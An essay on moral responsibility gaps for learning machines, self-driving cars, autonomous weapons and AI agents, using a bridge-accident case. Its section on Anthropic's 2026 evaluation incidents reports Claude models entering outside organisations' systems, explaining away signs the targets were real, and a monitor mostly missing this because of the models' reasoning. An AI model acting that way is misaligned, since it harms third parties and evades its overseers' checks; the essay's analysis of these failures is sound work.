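If a driver like Robyn had no real chance to take over, the can clause excuses her, however many people blame her. But if the car has injured someone, it seems wrong for nobody to be responsible, since people built the car and chose to use it. Some philosophers argue that often nobody will be responsible, because everyone else involved will have as good an excuse as the operator.

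### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He begins with the way we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, we blame the person who lit it. If it explodes, we blame the manufacturer. An operator who knows what a machine will do has control over it, and Matthias thinks that machines that learn during use take this control away. His argument can be put in five steps:

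1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. This requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers of a machine that goes on learning cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operators often can't either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
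4. So machines will cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.
5. People will not give up these machines, so such harms will become more common.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works.

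Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if we typically cannot justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because they designed the aircraft to make its own decisions and cannot predict them.
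3. The officer who sent it is not responsible, because the officer's orders did not determine whom it would attack.
4. The aircraft is not responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow accepts that we could insist on holding the officer responsible, but he objects that officers would then sometimes be held responsible for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

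Matthias and Sparrow both concentrate on what people could do once the machine was running. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without warning buyers of the dangers. Sparrow's conclusion implies that the officer could and should have left the aircraft on the ground. An officer who launches it knowing that nobody can control it is responsible for the lack of control, like the person who released sharks the day before a swimmer needed rescuing. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that someone who chooses to use a dangerous device driven by a random algorithm can be responsible for the harm it does.

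Sparrow could reply that the officer is responsible only for taking a risk and not for this particular bombing. But Dan, the drunk driver, did not need to know which pedestrian he would hit to be responsible for hitting them. If unlawful killings are a foreseeable result of using the aircraft, the officer is in much the same position.

### A man on a bridge

Suppose Pieter supervises nine lifting bridges from a control room, and software opens them for boats. One rainy evening, the software fails to detect a man who is still crossing and starts to raise the bridge. The man falls to his death eight seconds later. Stopping a bridge takes Pieter twelve seconds, because he has to find it on his screen, open a menu and confirm the command twice. He is also watching a boat pass another bridge, as his instructions require.

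Pieter could not have saved the man, and blaming him anyway would make him a moral crumple zone. But he was not the only one who failed to do something:

- The developer knew from its own trials that stopping a bridge took twelve seconds. It could have provided a button that did it in one.
- The bridge company, which is the deployer, had a safety plan that called for one operator for every three bridges, so that somebody would watch each opening. It assigned one operator to nine bridges to save money.
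- The control-room manager had received two reports that the software overlooked pedestrians in the rain. She could have sent a bridge keeper to open the bridge by hand in wet weather, but she ignored the reports.
- The regulator approved the system on the basis of the developer's documents, which left out the twelve seconds. It had the power to demand a live test, but normally did so only if the documents gave cause for concern.

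| Who | Could have | Should have | Attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieter | No, he needed twelve seconds and had eight | Yes, as a standing duty of his job | No |
| Developer | Not alone, since Pieter was watching another bridge and would not have pressed the button | Yes | Yes, jointly with the bridge company |
| Bridge company | Not alone, since an extra operator would still have needed twelve seconds | Yes | Yes, jointly with the developer |
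| Manager | Yes, a bridge keeper would have seen the man | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator | Yes, if a live test would have led it to refuse approval | Only if it had reason to distrust the documents | Probably not |

The last column assumes that the developer, the company and the manager have no other excuse, and it treats companies as agents. Anyone who doubts that a company can be responsible can ask the same questions about the people who approved the menu and the staffing.

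The regulator's excuse is ignorance, which Aquinas accepts only when someone could not have known or had no duty to know. Here the regulator could have found out, so its excuse depends on whether relying on documents was a reasonable way to do its job. If it was, the developer is to blame for a second omission, not mentioning the twelve seconds.

This accident leaves no responsibility gap, but it is an easy case because several people made ordinary mistakes. Suppose instead that the stop button works in one second, the company has followed its staffing plan, nobody has reported a problem, and the regulator has tested everything. The software still overlooks the man because of an unforeseeable fault, and an attentive operator presses the button half a second too late. Under the can-and-ought condition, nobody is responsible for his death.

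Matthias accepts this result in other cases. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, he thinks neither the technician steering it nor anyone else is responsible, and society bears the cost. The bridge case seems different because other people benefited from a system that exposed the man to danger, though it isn't obvious that benefiting from a risky system makes anyone responsible for the harm it does.

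### Drivers who cannot intervene

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask who is responsible when the operator could not have acted, in the case of self-driving cars that are safer than the average driver. They do not want liability so heavy that manufacturers stop developing cars that could save lives, but they would still hold a company liable for knowingly selling a car with a major safety defect.

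One alternative is to give the person in the car a duty to watch the road and intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think this duty is legitimate as long as it reduces accidents and covers only dangers the driver could reasonably be expected to anticipate in time. They doubt that drivers will have a real chance to intervene once cars become very safe. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If a self-driving car had one every 2 million kilometres, someone who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year would face an accident they were supposed to prevent once every 133 years on average.

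Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that if people typically cannot intervene, blaming them for failing to is a kind of defamation. When a state convicts someone of letting another person die through inattention, it tells the public that the convicted person did wrong, which is false if they never had a real chance to prevent the death. This argument supports the can clause even when no one is punished. Pieter was on duty and did not stop the bridge, but it would be false to suggest that he could have.

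The argument is about what people can typically do, so it does not excuse everyone. Suppose a passenger in a very safe self-driving car happens to look up, sees that the car is about to hit a child, and has a working brake within reach. The passenger may have had no duty to watch the road, but now has the same duty of easy rescue as the stranger beside the pool with a pole.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin then consider holding users responsible even if they have no duty to intervene. They reject blaming the particular user whose car crashes, because that user took the same risk as everyone else and was merely unlucky. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that bad luck could increase a driver's blame only if the driver had already done something wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that hardly any driver is faultless, since driving always puts other people at some risk, and that it would be absurd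 for a tiny fault to make a driver greatly to blame because of bad luck.

They prefer to make all users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on how far each user travels. Users have done nothing blameworthy, but they should bear the costs of the practice because they take part in it and it endangers others.

Nyholm mentions a worry based on Danaher's work on the "retribution gap". People who lose a relative often want to see somebody punished, and a tax is unlikely to satisfy them. But wanting to punish someone does not show that anyone deserves it. A better reason for caution is that a shared fund could pay out the same way for an unavoidable accident as for one that happened after a manager had ignored two warnings. The fund is a good way to deal with the harms that remain, but only after we have asked what everyone could and should have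 done.

### Humans as supervisors of the machine

Nyholm thinks that talk of responsibility gaps makes machines sound too independent. On his view, a self-driving car has a limited kind of agency, since it pursues goals and follows traffic rules. But it does not choose its destination, and it cannot defend its conduct or respond to criticism. It collaborates with humans who start, supervise and manage what it does. Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and directs it, so the adult is responsible.

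Which humans are responsible for a machine depends on how they supervise it. When a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in 2016, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Earlier that year, Google accepted some responsibility after one of its self-driving test cars hit a bus. Nyholm thinks it makes sense to treat the driver as responsible if the driver is actively supervising the car, and the engineers as responsible if they monitor its performance and update it. He suggests asking who can stop the machine, who is best placed to observe it, whose preferences it follows and who understands how it works.

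These questions are useful, but in the bridge case their answers are different people. Pieter has the stop command, the developer understands the software, and the company decides how to use it. The bank robbery is also a special case because the adult intends it, whereas nobody intended the bridge to rise under a pedestrian. When a harm is unintended, the person in charge may have been unable to prevent it, so Nyholm's view still needs the can clause. He allows that real responsibility gaps could arise if humans lost control of a machine altogether.

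Other replies to Sparrow rely on rank or agreement. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* looks for responsibility within the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015) proposes that someone who takes up a prestigious office could accept responsibility in advance for what a machine does. Such an agreement can create a duty to explain or compensate, but it cannot give that person the power to stop the machine. Blame would be fair only if the person could at least have refused to use the machine or limited its use.

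### Meaningful human control

Many governments have agreed that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, without saying exactly what this means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control into two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
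- *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design or use the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects.

One example of a failure of tracking is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work well, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The bridge software might similarly have learned to recognise something that usually goes with an empty bridge in dry weather, in which case it would have seemed to work until it rained.

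The tracing condition is about what people understand, whereas tracing in the earlier sense bases responsibility on a past fault. An example about pilots connects the two. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check beforehand whether a plane's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for a later collision, even if by then the system has made it unavoidable. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so designers must make the check reasonably easy.

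Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a responsibility gap can arise when this understanding is divided between people. In their example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept this responsibility but have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the tracing condition because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

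Other people may still be to blame. The programmers could have made sure that the commanders knew the weapon's limits, and probably should have. Whoever organised the training could and should have made it adequate. Nobody would be to blame only if none of these people had reason to suspect the misunderstanding. The tracing condition is therefore more useful for designing a system and training its users than for deciding whom to blame afterwards, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present it mainly as a design requirement.

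### Setting rules for an AI agent

Pilots and weapons commanders have particular decisions to prepare for, but an AI agent may take so many small steps that a supervisor can't usefully approve or stop each one. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of an academic whose agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour. If she approves every reply, the agent saves her little work, but if she only reviews the overall pattern later, she may discover too late that it has been turning down her students' requests for meetings. Each refusal may have looked reasonable, since students tend to ask at short notice.

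Baum and colleagues conclude that much of her duty shifts to before the agent starts. She should set out what it is for, what it may do, which considerations matter (such as confidentiality and her commitment to her students), and when it must hand a decision back to her. She should then inspect what it has done and revise the rules. If the available technology cannot make an agent follow such rules in a way she can check, she should not use one yet.

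They also argue that she must answer for harms that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. They call this *strict moral answerability*, where "strict" means "regardless of fault", as in law. She must explain herself to the people entitled to an explanation, such as a student who missed out on supervision. She can justify the refusals by showing that they were right, or admit that they were wrong but offer an excuse, for instance that she could not reasonably have known about the gap in her rules. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

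This may seem to abandon the can clause. David Shoemaker has objected that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If the academic could not have foreseen that the agent would send a confidential draft to the wrong person, she seems to have had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from Kiener's earlier work. She had a *prior* opportunity, meaning a chance to take precautions against harms of this kind, even though she had no *situational* opportunity, meaning a chance to stop this harm when it was about to happen.

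To write this as a condition, let H be a kind of harm that includes the outcome O, let G be the act of taking precautions against H, and let t′ be some time before O:

$$\text{Answerable}(A,O) \rightarrow \exists t'\,\big(\text{Can}(A,G,t') \wedge \text{Ought}(A,G,t')\big)$$

The can clause now applies to an earlier time and is also weaker. The academic must have been able to guard against breaches of confidentiality in general, but she need not have been able to prevent this one. Nor does the condition require that she neglected anything. If she took every precaution she should have, she is still answerable, not for an omission but because she put the agent to work in a role where she had a duty to protect other people.

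The original condition still applies to blame, so we could blame her only if we found a precaution that she could and should have taken and that would have prevented the breach. Baum and colleagues therefore keep the can clause for blame, but they require an explanation from people we cannot blame.

The weaker clause still excludes some people. Suppose an employer requires a clerk to use an agent but does not let the clerk change its rules or switch it off. The clerk had no chance to take precautions, so the employer should answer for the agent. Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and say it would need further work to cover organisations. If it can be extended to them, the bridge company would still owe the man's family an explanation in the version of the accident where nobody was at fault.

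### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

Several AI tests in 2026 went wrong because nobody had checked whether the models could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how the company's Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environments, knew this.

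Their ignorance excuses them only if they could not have known about the connection or had no duty to find out. They could have known. In July, Anthropic listed several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests live and reading the records more thoroughly. They also had plenty of time to intervene, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, compared with Pieter's eight seconds. The January incident happened months before the others, so examining its records promptly might have revealed the problem in time to prevent the later ones.

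The case for checking this connection was strong, even allowing for hindsight and the fact that testers cannot check everything. The testers had deliberately removed the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. That is safe only if the test environment contains the models, so the testers had a duty to make sure that it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards.

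Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. This resembles the example of the programmers and commanders, and is a weak excuse. Either company could have discovered the problem by testing the connection, so each meets the can clause on its own, unlike the workers in Two Buttons. How much blame each deserves depends partly on who they had agreed would check. If they had no such agreement, that was also an omission. Anthropic says it is making changes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it presents this as part of a blameless review, so it is accepting the job of fixing the problems, not admitting to all the fault.

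It is harder to say what Anthropic should have done about the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had often described their surroundings as part of the exercise. In September, it revised this view, finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly continued with their task. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5.

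Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible ones where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable, and now thinks that leaving out these tasks was a mistake. It later trained an experimental version with more of them. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1.

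Anthropic could have trained the model differently, which would probably have made the incident less likely. It is less clear whether the company should have known this. Its tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two versions, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Given that evidence, the training decision was a more understandable mistake than failing to check the connection.

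The models' misconduct does not excuse the failure to contain them. Companies test models before release because they don't yet know what the models will do, and containment is supposed to protect outsiders if a model behaves badly. Better monitoring might not have been enough. One of Anthropic's monitors, later tried on the Mythos 5 records, flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. New monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built those after the July disclosure. Closing the connection was a simpler precaution, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents.

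These findings come from Anthropic's investigation of its own conduct. The company has also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, wide access to records and staff for a separate investigation.

### When many people each do a little wrong

In the bridge accident, the manager could have prevented the death by herself. Without her, the developer and the company could each say that doing its own part would have changed nothing. The problem gets worse as more people become involved. Suppose ten teams each skip a safety check, and each check would have had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a fatal fault. The chance of missing the fault would have been:

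$$\text{one check: } 0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{ten checks: } 0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

Each team can truthfully say that it would probably have missed the fault, although together they had an 89 per cent chance of finding it.

Applying the can-and-ought condition to the teams jointly avoids the conclusion that nobody is responsible. Together they could very probably have found the fault, and each had a duty to do its part. But as with Tomas's unreliable brake, the condition does not specify how high the chance of success has to be. There is also the person who decided to rely on ten weak checks without making anyone responsible for seeing that they were done, and who could probably have prevented the accident alone.

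This answer does not work if the teams belong to separate companies whose products interact in a way that none of them could have foreseen. Nobody had the job of looking at the whole system, and perhaps nobody should have known that someone needed to. The condition then leaves no one to blame for the first accident. After that, the companies and their regulators know about the danger, so they will not have the same excuse for a second one.

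### Careless operators and faulty systems

Looking for faults higher up still leaves operators responsible for their own failings. Suppose Pieter had been asleep when the bridge opened. He still could not have stopped it in eight seconds, so he is responsible for sleeping on duty but not for the man's death. The verdict is the same for Kemal, whose stop button was disconnected.

Now suppose Pieter had only three bridges to watch and a button that worked in one second. If he was asleep by choice, the death is attributable to him, and the manager's failure to act on the reports does not excuse him. Baum and colleagues deny that a larger share of responsibility for one person leaves less for everyone else. Pieter and the manager can each be fully responsible for a death that either could have prevented.

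Operators can also be responsible for what they failed to do earlier. If Pieter had known for a year that stopping a bridge took twelve seconds and had never mentioned it, he could and should have reported it. If a report would have led the company to replace the menu, he shares responsibility for the death even though he could do nothing that night. If he had reported it several times and the company had ignored him, he has a good excuse, and the company is harder to excuse than he is.

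Some operators might pay less attention if they expect their employers to take the blame, but operators who expect to be blamed whatever happens also have little reason to be careful. The fairest incentive is to blame operators for failing to do what they could have done, which requires finding out what they were able to do.

### Compensation without an explanation

The law could avoid many of these questions by making the bridge company pay for any injury its bridges cause, as Germany does with the keepers of cars. The company would then have a financial incentive to make its bridges safer. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's shared insurance would weaken that incentive unless premiums reflected each company's safety record.

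But paying compensation does not settle who was to blame. The company would owe the same amount whether the manager had ignored two reports or no one could have foreseen the fault. Baum and colleagues separate the question of who must pay from that of who must give an account. Sparrow thinks relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it, and the family of a man who died on a bridge has a similar claim.

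Other people need that explanation too, because if the insurer pays and nobody investigates further, stopping any of the other eight bridges will still take twelve seconds.
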